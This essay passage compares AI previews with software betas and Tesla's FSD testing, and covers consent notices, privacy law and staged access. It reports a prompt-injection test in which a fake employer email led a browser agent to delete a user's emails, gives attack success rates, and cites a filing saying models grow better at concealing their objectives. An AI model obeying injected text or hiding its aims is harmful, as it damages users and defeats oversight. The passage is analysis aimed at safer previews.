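Tesla admitted drivers to its beta in stages, starting in October 2020 with a small group of employees and customers. A year later, it opened the beta to owners who applied and let their cars score their driving on measures such as hard braking and following too closely. Tesla first required a perfect score, then lowered the required score. In November 2022 it dropped the requirement for North American owners who had bought the software, which by then cost $15,000. Most of these testers were paying the developer, which is the reverse of the fifth level of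 agreement.

Grading the applicants was a good idea. The driver is one of the system's main safeguards, so it makes sense to start with careful drivers. But their results are a poor guide to what will happen when everyone else joins.

In January 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator for car safety, asked Tesla to recall the software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 362,758 cars and lists four situations in which the software could break traffic laws or customs:

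- driving through certain intersections on a yellow light that was about to turn red
- stopping too briefly at some stop signs
- adjusting speed incorrectly where the limit changes
- going straight on from some turn-only lanes

Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out what it called a voluntary recall. It knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and of no injuries or deaths. Tesla could send the repair over the internet, so nobody had to bring in a car. It also pointed out that before drivers first used the system, they had to acknowledge their duty to supervise it.

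The recall didn't end the problems. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes cars that ran red lights or crossed into oncoming lanes. There were also 11 reports of cars using the wrong lane at an intersection. Some went straight from a turn-only lane, which was one of the faults in the 2023 recall. Tesla had changed the software a great deal in between, so the cause may be different, but the repair evidently hadn't permanently removed this kind of failure.

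A second investigation concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and other conditions that blind the cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency knows of nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system didn't detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June and began work on an update a day later. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that some crashes went unreported, because they couldn't be identified consistently from Tesla's internal data.

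Neither investigation has moved quickly. In the traffic case, Tesla told NHTSA in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, and it later got a second extension, according to Electrek (2026). In March, the agency upgraded the visibility case to cover an estimated 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that such an upgrade typically precedes a recall. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's questions, including a request for a list of the changes Tesla had made.

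Tesla's programme has kept growing. The company no longer calls the software a beta and now sells it in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It has also begun to run driverless taxis. In October, NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that these taxis, which number about 1,000, speed in school zones (Fred Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes for which federal records listed one of Tesla's driving systems as switched on. The public versions of those records are redacted, so outsiders can learn little about what went wrong.

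Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers the car can't drive itself, while regulators say that many drivers in accidents got no warning before the car behaved erratically, as the Canadian radio station CKOM reported. Both can be true, but a general warning on the first day doesn't help a driver who has half a second to react. The name "Full Self-Driving" also contradicts the warning. A more accurate name was possible, since Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026 after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

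However well informed the drivers were, nobody asked for the consent of other people on or near the road. In six of the crashes in the traffic investigation, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a 76-year-old woman's home near Houston and killed her as she stood inside. The driver told the police that the automated system was on, but it isn't clear whether it played any part, according to Bernard Condon's Associated Press article *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

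The best defence of testing on public roads is that the software makes the roads safer for everyone. Tesla has said many times that FSD is far safer than human driving. If this is right, the average bystander gains from the test. But in a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) drew on a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind those claims weak and misleading. A developer that uses its safety record to justify exposing bystanders to risk should let outsiders check that record, and the redactions make it harder to check.

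### Comparing the failures

The table compares the two cases with a preview of a chatbot or an AI agent.

| | Windows update, 2018 | Tesla's FSD | AI preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer reproduce and repair the fault? | Yes, within days | Sometimes | Usually it can only make the fault rarer |
| What can a failure damage? | Files | People and vehicles | A user's beliefs, decisions or health; with agents, also money and accounts |
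| Can the user recognise a failure? | Yes, on looking for the files | Yes, but perhaps too late | Often not |
| Does it expose bystanders? | Rarely | Yes, everyone nearby | Sometimes with chatbots, often with agents |
| What can the tester fall back on? | A backup or a second PC | Taking the wheel, if there is time | Another tool, for most tasks |

The Windows fault was easy to reproduce because it occurred under a few definite conditions. Anyone at Microsoft could set up a PC with a redirected folder, install the update and see whether the files survived. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same message may produce a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. Further training or a filter may reduce that rate, but one harmless reply doesn't show that it has. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 30,000 replies without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below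 1 in 10,000. Ordinary programs also have intermittent faults, so this is a difference of degree, though a large one.

Tesla's software is somewhere in between. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but it is harder to know whether Tesla also fixed the fault at intersections where nobody has complained.

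The same failure rate can mean very different risks. The Windows update deleted files in 0.01% of installations, and Snapchat reported that 0.01% of My AI's replies were unwanted. But people install a major Windows update once or twice a year, whereas a regular chatbot user might receive 1,000 replies in a year, which gives them nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one unwanted reply. Most of Snapchat's unwanted replies were fairly trivial, but the same arithmetic applies to serious failures.

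Users' ability to recognise a failure matters most, because testers can't report a fault they don't notice. People usually notice when their files disappear, though it might take months if they rarely open the folder. But a chatbot's false answer looks just like a true one. Mims mentions that such an error got into Google's first advertisement for its chatbot, and if Google's staff missed it, ordinary users are unlikely to do better. Celeste Kidd also told Mims that a chatbot can state biased opinions from the internet as if they were facts, and that users may never realise it.

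Software companies tell beta testers to back up their files or use a second computer. AI testers can take some similar precautions, such as giving an agent a separate email account with nothing valuable in it. Someone who wants a recipe can also go back to an ordinary search engine. But a backup can't undo the harm to a person who has spent weeks confiding in a chatbot and now believes that the neighbours are spies.

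Software companies themselves seem to recognise the limits of beta testing. They run open betas of browsers and games, but no manufacturer runs an open beta of a pacemaker. So even within the software industry, the precedent covers only products whose failures are tolerable. Tesla is an exception, but its record is a poor reason to make more exceptions.

Most chatbot failures are no worse than a crashed browser, and for those failures the comparison with beta testing holds. It fails when the same chatbot discusses suicide, medication or divorce, as any general chatbot will.

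### What AI developers can take from beta testing

The opt-in is the part of software beta testing that carries over best to AI systems. Before people installed anything, the 2019 Insider warning described what might go wrong, how hard it would be to go back, and how to stay on the old version. An AI developer can give the same information on a sign-up page. Going back is also easier for people who use a chatbot on the developer's servers, because they can return to the previous model without reinstalling anything.

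Adding users in stages also suits AI systems, provided the developer considers how serious problems are. Microsoft mistakenly judged problems by the number of people who reported them. Tesla expanded its rollout from a few hundred thousand cars to about three million while serious failures kept appearing, which is the opposite of how a staged rollout should work. An AI developer shouldn't admit more people just because few have complained.

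A developer can roll back a hosted AI system faster than Microsoft could roll back Windows, because it can switch all users back at once. But a rollback doesn't undo harm that has already happened. Microsoft's repair protected people who hadn't yet installed the update, while those who had already lost files had to rely on support staff, who might not be able to recover them. If someone has acted on dangerous medical advice from an AI system, the harm may be permanent.

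The presumption that a software beta's failures are harmless and visible doesn't apply to AI previews, so people's acceptance of software betas is no reason to skip consent for an AI preview. A developer that wants to rely on the comparison should show that users would notice the worst failures it expects and could undo the damage. If it can't, its preview is more like Tesla's beta than an early version of a browser.

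## Telling early users what they are agreeing to

The sign-up page for an AI preview needs to tell people more than a software beta's warning does. A valid notice covers at least six things:

1. the known failures and how often each occurs
2. who should stay out
3. what the developer records, and who reads it
4. how to report a failure
5. how to leave without losing the ordinary service
6. who pays if the system causes harm

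It should also give the purpose of the test, since nobody can give informed consent to a study they think is a product launch. People should see all of this before they send their first message, not a week into the preview, as happened with Bing.

Developers rarely give failure rates. The warning "It can make mistakes" applies both to a chatbot that occasionally gets a date wrong and to one that occasionally encourages suicide, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to join. A developer that has replayed old conversations or hired red teamers already has rough figures it could share. If it hasn't measured a failure it worries about, it can say so.

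### A sample notice

Suppose an invented company wants 10,000 people to try Harbour, a new general chatbot, and already runs an older one. Its notice could read:

> Harbour is unfinished, and we are studying how it fails. In our tests, 1 answer in 40 contained a false statement and 1 in 20,000 encouraged self-harm. It will also fail in ways we haven't seen. Please don't join if you are under 18 or need support with your mental health. We keep chats for 60 days. Software scans them all, and safety staff read those it flags. We train on yours only if you tick this box. Press the flag to report an answer. A person will reply within two days. Press Leave to return to our regular assistant at no cost. We'll then delete your chats. If Harbour harms you, we'll pay proven losses up to $10,000. You keep all your legal rights.

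The opening line gives the purpose. Many companies would readily write "unfinished" but leave out "studying", even though being studied is what makes the user a test subject.

Someone who reads 200 of Harbour's answers should expect about five false statements and has about a 1% chance of seeing an answer that encourages self-harm. The company should also calculate these figures for the whole preview. If all 10,000 testers read 200 answers each, about 100 answers will encourage self-harm, and a notice doesn't make that acceptable. Having to publish the rate might persuade the company to fix the problem first.

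The line about staying out is meant for people who talk to the chatbot about suicide, since they bear most of this risk. It is the weakest line in the notice because lonely or desperate people may join anyway, so the company still needs an age check and a safe response for anyone who mentions a crisis.

The paragraph about records separates staff review of chats from model training, which companies often combine. Staff have to read flagged chats to learn much from the test, so people who object to that should not join. People can refuse to let a model be trained on their chats and still take part, so the box for allowing it starts unchecked.

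The company promises a reply because people stop reporting when nothing seems to happen. It also has to brief whoever answers, which Microsoft apparently failed to do in India.

Leaving must carry no penalty, or people will stay in a test they no longer want to be in. The company should explain beside the tick box that deleting chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

The last line covers compensation, which most notices leave out. The $10,000 is an invented figure for claims the company would settle without contesting them, and it doesn't limit what a court could award. If a company finds that sum alarming, it probably expects more harm than it has admitted.

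The notice for an agent that can act for its user would also need to say what the agent can access and which accounts to keep away from it, as Anthropic's warning to Chrome testers shows. Whatever the product, the company should check that people understood the notice. It could ask new testers whether staff might read their chats, and rewrite the notice if many answer incorrectly.

### Preview labels and beta clauses

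Most early users get a label and a contract instead. "Beta" suggests the product is nearly ready. "Research preview" suggests someone is doing research, but leaves unclear whether they are studying the model or its users. "Experimental" could describe a new button or a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A company can use any of these labels for a photo filter or for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

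OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview when it launched in November 2022. By early 2023, OpenAI was using a few short screens to tell first-time users that it wanted outside feedback to improve its systems and make them safer. It warned them that answers could be false or offensive and weren't meant as advice, and that its trainers might review conversations, so people shouldn't share anything sensitive. It didn't give failure rates or say who would pay for harm, but a person who read the screens had reached the third level of agreement, "told." By 2025, the standing notice under the message box had been shortened to "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

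The contracts mainly protect the company. OpenAI's service terms have included a section on services offered as an alpha, preview, early access or beta. OpenAI supplied these services "as-is", didn't promise that they would be free of errors or keep people's content secure, and excluded them from its promises to cover customers' legal costs. Its 2025 consumer terms also limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater, so the limit for someone using a free preview was $100.

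A careful reader can learn from such a clause that the user pays for harm. But someone who accepts the terms without reading them, as nearly everyone does, is still at the second level of agreement.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can also use a preview label to justify withholding information. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, as "experimental" and without a model card, a document reporting a model's test results and limitations. Developers and paying subscribers got it first. Within days, Google also gave it to users of the free Gemini app, with usage limits.

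Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not yet published the model card because it considered the model an experimental release. The company wanted to release it in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before the full launch. Doshi said Google had already done safety testing and red teaming, and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

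Critics replied that Google had promised more openness than this, most recently at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, and several outside experts complained it contained too little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

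Google had a point, since a report on a model that changes every few weeks soon goes out of date. The missing card also didn't mean that nobody had tested the model. But Doshi's explanation would suit a trial with a few hundred developers much better than a release to everyone with a free app. Users also need a list of known faults more while the developer is still finding them than after the repairs. Google could have published a dated page of provisional results and replaced it later.

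### What happens to the conversations

Early users also supply data, often without choosing to. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined 28 privacy policies, help pages and similar documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default.

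The evidence is thinner for Amazon than for the others. Its written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, and their summary chart lists Amazon's practice as "not specified". Anthropic joined the group only in late 2025. Before that, it trained on chats only if people opted in, but in August it announced a switch to an opt-out.

An opt-out is a poor substitute for asking for consent because, as King and colleagues point out, most people never change a default, especially one whose effects they can't see. OpenAI labelled its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which makes refusing sound selfish. The researchers found clear ways to opt out at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not at Meta, and their paper contradicts itself about Google. Companies typically excluded business customers' chats from training unless the customer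 opted in, so they evidently can ask first.

Someone who wanted to know all this in advance would have had to search for it. The researchers needed six documents for OpenAI alone. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, or for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Anthropic kept them for 30 days if a person had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training. Most of these policies date from May 2025 and may have changed since, but they show how much policy text a paragraph like Harbour's has to replace.

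In 2026 Anthropic added a rule that it keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Automated systems scan the stored text for harmful content. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, a person assembling a cyberattack could ask for one harmless-looking piece at a time.

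The rule mattered most to businesses that had negotiated for Anthropic to store nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported in June that the rule overrode those agreements, though Anthropic wouldn't train on the stored text and would log any staff access. Businesses objected, and in September *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was dropping the requirement.

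The 30-day minimum is still the default, so "drops" is too strong. Anthropic now lets eligible business customers use the three Fable models for internal work without storage, until they can keep the monitoring data on cloud servers they control. Consumers didn't get this option, but the rule changed less for them because 30 days was already the shortest storage period in the policy that King and colleagues examined.

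The rule is reasonable, because monitoring finds failures that users don't report. Anthropic's page is also more specific than most, because it lists the models, the number of days and the reason. But people have to look for this help page, and it refers them elsewhere to learn how the company uses the data it stores. A tester would still want to know when a human might read a conversation.

### What Anthropic told investors

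Companies disclose risks much more fully to people who might buy their shares than to early users. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the filing an American company must submit before first selling shares to the public. Two weeks later, in the New Republic article *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Barnes (2026) credited the company with trying to make its products safe but found that troubling questions remained.

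The section on risks is unusually long. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The table pairs some of the warnings with an equivalent sentence for early users.

| What Anthropic told investors | What an early user could be told |
|---|---|
| Its safeguards "are incomplete", and people have got around them | "People have got past our filters before, and some will again." |
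| Its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, so its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline | "The system may behave differently from how it behaved in our tests." |
| Its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place | "We may not have finished the safeguards for this version." |
| The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident | "In a very large accident, there may not be enough money to compensate everyone." |

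The remark about safeguards appears in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and those about measurement and insurance appear in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

A person chatting with Claude mostly sees a reminder that it can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. Anyone can read the rest in the filing, and Anthropic also publishes long safety reports on its models. But someone signing up for a chatbot won't consult a securities filing first, and reading all 69,800 words of it wouldn't help them much. Lawyers write these sections partly as a defence against lawsuits, so they include remote possibilities alongside likely ones and seldom give a probability.

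The filing is also a poor template because, as Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, it covers what shareholders could lose but not how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills, though an ordinary user is far more likely to suffer either than a catastrophe. Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm to other people.

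That would be useful to regulators and journalists, but early users need something much shorter. The filing does show that Anthropic can admit plainly that its safeguards have gaps, and a company willing to tell investors this has no good reason to leave it off a sign-up page.

### The EU's rule on consent

As of December 2026, no law generally requires a notice like Harbour's for an ordinary chatbot preview, though several laws require parts of one. The American rules on research subjects (the Common Rule) don't apply to most companies.

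The closest is the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, which requires "freely-given informed consent" from people before they take part in certain tests of AI systems in real-world conditions. According to The Art of Service's compliance guide, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61*, the company's explanation must include the purpose of the test, any inconvenience, how long people will take part, and their right to refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. The company must also tell participants how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. By this standard, Harbour's notice is missing an end date for the preview.

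The EU AI Act's *Article 60* governs the tests themselves. The company needs a testing plan and a regulator's approval. Testing can normally last six months, and the company can extend it once. It must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It remains liable for any damage under ordinary law, so participants don't sign away their claims. The Act's *Recital 141* justifies these guarantees by the tests' possible consequences for individuals.

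The articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Originally they covered the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. In July 2026, a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus amended the Act to extend this kind of testing to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) also lets member states permit tests of AI in a further group of products, including cars and aircraft, if they adopt detailed rules for them and notify the European Commission.

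A general chatbot isn't on the list, so most chatbot previews fall outside the consent article. They also don't count as tests under the Act, which are temporary trials run before a product reaches the market to check whether it meets the rules for high-risk systems. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in the course of its business has normally put it on the market already, even if the chatbot is free and is called a "preview".

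Calling a public preview "research" doesn't exempt it from the EU AI Act. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. However, the Act doesn't require companies to ask for consent unless the system is high-risk.

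Oddly, a company testing exam-marking software on 20 students under Article 60 needs a documented agreement from each of them, while a company opening a chatbot to a million people has to tell them that they are talking to an AI system but not that they are helping to test it. A chatbot that confirms someone's delusions can do more damage than a badly marked exam. Lawmakers had a sensible reason to start with systems that decide who gets a job or a loan, but the size of a test and the severity of its failures matter too.

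### Which dates the EU postponed

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. The rules for AI in regulated products follow in 2028, when the Act will take full effect, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026.

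The start date for Articles 60 and 61 doesn't seem to have changed. They are in a different part of the Act, which applied from 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the extension to regulated products.

The postponement may still weaken the consent rule for now. The special testing regime is useful to a company mainly because it allows the company to try out a high-risk system that doesn't yet meet the requirements. Those requirements don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so a company could apparently launch its exam-marking software as a beta without needing the procedure that includes consent. Article 61 probably wouldn't stop it, though other laws might.

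People who think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator, even if they weren't users. A new EU directive on product liability will also help to settle who pays for harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product, covers medically recognised psychological harm, and doesn't let companies use contracts to exclude their liability. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, and member states have to write it into their own laws.

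### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more widely than the consent article, because it covers almost any chatbot that handles the personal data of people in the EU. A company must tell people why it collects their data, who will receive it, how long it will keep it and what rights they have. These requirements meet most of the third item on the list for a valid notice, which is what the developer records and who reads it.

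Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without asking for consent if it has another legal ground. One such ground is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data it needs for a genuine purpose unless people's interests and rights outweigh that purpose. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest. People can object to this use, but they first have to know about it. Health data and other sensitive categories have stricter rules, which are hard to follow because people can bring up an illness in any conversation.

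Regulators have used this law to make companies improve their privacy notices. In spring 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the company hadn't told people enough about what it collected. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy and returned about a month later, after OpenAI made its privacy information easier to find, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and added an age check for Italian users.

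The GDPR governs what happens to a person's data, not whether the company may expose that person to a faulty system. Even if the company complied fully, someone could validly consent to the storage of their chats without ever learning that the chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm.

### American rules on deception

The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. Suppose Harbour's developer had measured the self-harm rate and written only that the chatbot "can make mistakes". The FTC could argue that a reasonable person would take this to mean wrong answers, and that some people wouldn't have joined if they had known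 about the self-harm rate.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A clear notice helps the developer because people who know about a risk can more easily avoid it. It helps much less if people can't judge the risk, for instance because the system's failure distorts what they believe.

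Section 5 doesn't require informed consent. A company that says little may be legally safer than one that makes promises and breaks them, which gives companies a reason to write vague notices. Enforcement has also been light. King and colleagues counted three cases in which the FTC made companies delete both personal data and the algorithms built with it, but no privacy cases against a large developer of language models. That may be changing. *FTC Demands Answers From OpenAI and Anthropic About AI Safety* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that the agency has subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The subpoenas are demands for information and don't show that either company did anything wrong.

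State laws fill some of the gaps. California's privacy law requires companies to disclose what personal data they collect and why, and lets residents have it corrected or deleted. But it doesn't require companies to ask adults before training on their chats. King and colleagues recommend making companies ask, and a developer could do so without waiting for a law.

### Rules for children

Children are the only group for whom American law clearly requires permission in advance. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if their online service is aimed at such children or they know a user is that young. The FTC's 2025 update to the rules requires separate consent before a company discloses a child's information to outsiders for training AI, and bars companies from keeping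 children's information indefinitely.

Teenagers get much less protection. The federal law covers only children under 13, although a 15-year-old is hardly better able than a younger child to judge a company's self-harm statistics. In the EU, a company that relies on consent to use a child's data must get it from a parent until the child is 16, though some countries have lowered that age, to as young as 13. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to warn that these products may not suit some minors. It is one of the few legal rules on telling people who should not use a product.

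Companies' rules for teenage users vary. In 2025, King and colleagues found that Microsoft accepted teenagers but didn't train its models on their chats, while Google trained on them only if the teenager opted in. Meta and OpenAI also allowed accounts from age 13 but didn't say they treated teenagers' chats differently, so the researchers inferred that both probably trained on them by default. Anthropic barred anyone under 18 but didn't check ages before people created accounts.

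An age limit alone mainly protects the company, because a child who ignores it has broken the rules and become harder to notice. If teenagers might want the product, the developer should assume some will get in, and should look for signs of them in the conversations it already monitors. When it finds a teenager, it should close the preview to that person, delete their chats and return them to a service suitable for their age. Adding a parent's signature to Harbour's notice wouldn't be enough for a preview with Harbour's failure rates, since a parent who agrees to data collection still can't be there for every conversation.

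## Running a preview and deciding when to stop it

An honest notice lets people decide whether to accept a risk, but the developer decides how large the risk is. It has six choices to make, roughly in this order:

1. whom to admit
2. how many people to admit
3. which functions to withhold
4. what to monitor
5. what will trigger a pause
6. what must be true before more people get access

A developer should settle all six before the first person joins. Stopping will be harder later, when it has customers waiting and a launch date to meet. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, is a useful case because the company published test results at the start, middle and end of its preview.

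### Whom to admit

In August 2025, Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that can read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the pilot began with a waitlist and 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups weren't "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive".

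Those are sensible criteria, but a Max subscription doesn't show that someone meets them. The plan cost $100 or $200 a month, according to BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser*, so these testers were paying the developer, as Tesla's were. That price mostly selects for enthusiasm and income. Anthropic would have learned more from a short application form, for example by asking whether the browser was logged in to an employer's systems.

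Willison (2025) called Anthropic's approach the "most open-eyed" so far, but thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about prompt injection. One of Anthropic's own tests supports this. An email that seemed to come from the user's employer said messages had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic advised testers to start with sites they trusted, which for most people includes their own inbox.

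If Willison is right, a developer can't rely on testers to spot attacks. It should choose testers who would lose little if an attack succeeded in the browser they will use, and then limit what the agent can do there.

### Admitting organisations before the public

In 2026 OpenAI twice gave a new model to selected organisations before the public. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it previewed on 26 June, at the US government's request, to partners whose participation it had shared with the government. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI hadn't named any of them. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began opening the model to the general public on 9 July, after the government approved a broad release.

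GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), some cybersecurity customers got it that day and other paying customers were due to get it later, but not people on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan.

A developer can agree terms with each of 20 organisations and phone their security staff when something goes wrong. Most people at these organisations will use the model for work, so few are likely to confide in it about personal matters such as a divorce. Both models were also unusually good at finding flaws in software. Defenders who get such a model first have some time to repair their systems before attackers can use it.

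Organisations can also show whether safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, which a random sample of the public couldn't. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives this as one purpose of the preview. If a program monitoring Sol's answers detected possible misuse in a higher-risk case, it could pause the answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. Defensive security work can look like an attack, so security teams would soon notice if these pauses interrupted their work too often.

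A preview limited to 20 organisations can't show much about how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, so their results may not apply to the version everyone else will get. And even when a company agrees to a test, its employees may not have agreed to it.

The main complaint about selected access is that it favours insiders. Park (2026) pointed out in *The Federal Gate* that nearly all developers were shut out while the government approved unnamed partners one at a time. A company on the list could build products with Sol while its competitors waited, and outsiders couldn't check whether it was chosen for its security work or its connections. OpenAI itself objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders, and said it shouldn't become the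 long-term default.

Sol's head start was only 13 days, which limits the unfairness, but it could be longer for later models. Under a voluntary framework that President Trump set up by executive order, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before even their trusted partners get it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

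Early access can be both a privilege, which critics say goes unfairly to insiders, and a burden, which they say falls on unwitting testers. Organisations that sought out a powerful model and have their own security staff are well placed to bear the burden. The unfairness comes mainly from secrecy. To make a preview fairer, a developer could publish its criteria for choosing participants, take applications from small companies and non-profits, set an end date, and name the participants afterwards.

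### How many people to admit

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

How bad that rate is depends on how many people use the agent. The expected number of successful attacks in a month is:

users × share of users who meet an attack × attack success rate

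Suppose that 1% of users meet one attack each month. For the pilot and for a release to a million people, this gives:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.112 = 1.12

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.112 = 1,120

The 1% is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. Anthropic measured the 11.2% in autonomous mode, an experimental setting in which Claude skipped most requests for approval. By default, Claude asked before taking high-risk actions such as buying something or sharing personal data. These requests should stop some attacks, although people who see many of them may start approving them without reading.

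With these figures, about one tester a month would suffer a successful attack, and Anthropic could realistically find and help that person. "Catastrophic" seems too strong for the pilot, but it fairly describes what the same agent would do among a million people. The cap on numbers therefore protected the public far more than the safeguards did, because it kept the number of people exposed a thousand times smaller, while the safeguards roughly halved the success rate.

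The share of users who encounter an attack would probably also rise with the size of the release, because criminals have much more reason to write attacks for an agent with millions of users than for one with 1,000.

A developer can use the same formula to set a limit. If its staff can properly help five victims a month, the largest preview it should run at these rates is:

5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.112) ≈ 4,500 users

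The preview also has to be large enough for the developer to learn from it. Over three months, 1,000 users would suffer an average of 3.36 successful attacks between them, which gives a 97% chance of at least one. If the developer notices every successful attack, a preview of this size is about right. If it notices only one in ten, the chance that it notices any falls to 29%, and improving the monitoring would be safer than admitting more people.

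### Which functions to withhold

Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from financial services, adult content and pirated content. It also advised testers not to use the agent on sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information, but left the decision to them. Blocks are much more dependable than advice, so a developer should use them wherever it expects irreversible damage. For example, an agent that tidies an inbox doesn't need permission to delete messages permanently, because it could move them to a folder that the user empties later.

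OpenAI withheld one dangerous function from GPT-6 Astra's wider release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its access programme for security work.

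Blocking only dangerous uses is fairer than keeping the whole model from everyone outside a chosen group, but it depends on the safeguards working. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI needed its other safeguards to catch the remaining 8.5%.

Extra safeguards also inconvenience users. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. An early user who is wrongly blocked loses some time, which is usually a much smaller harm than the one the check is meant to prevent.

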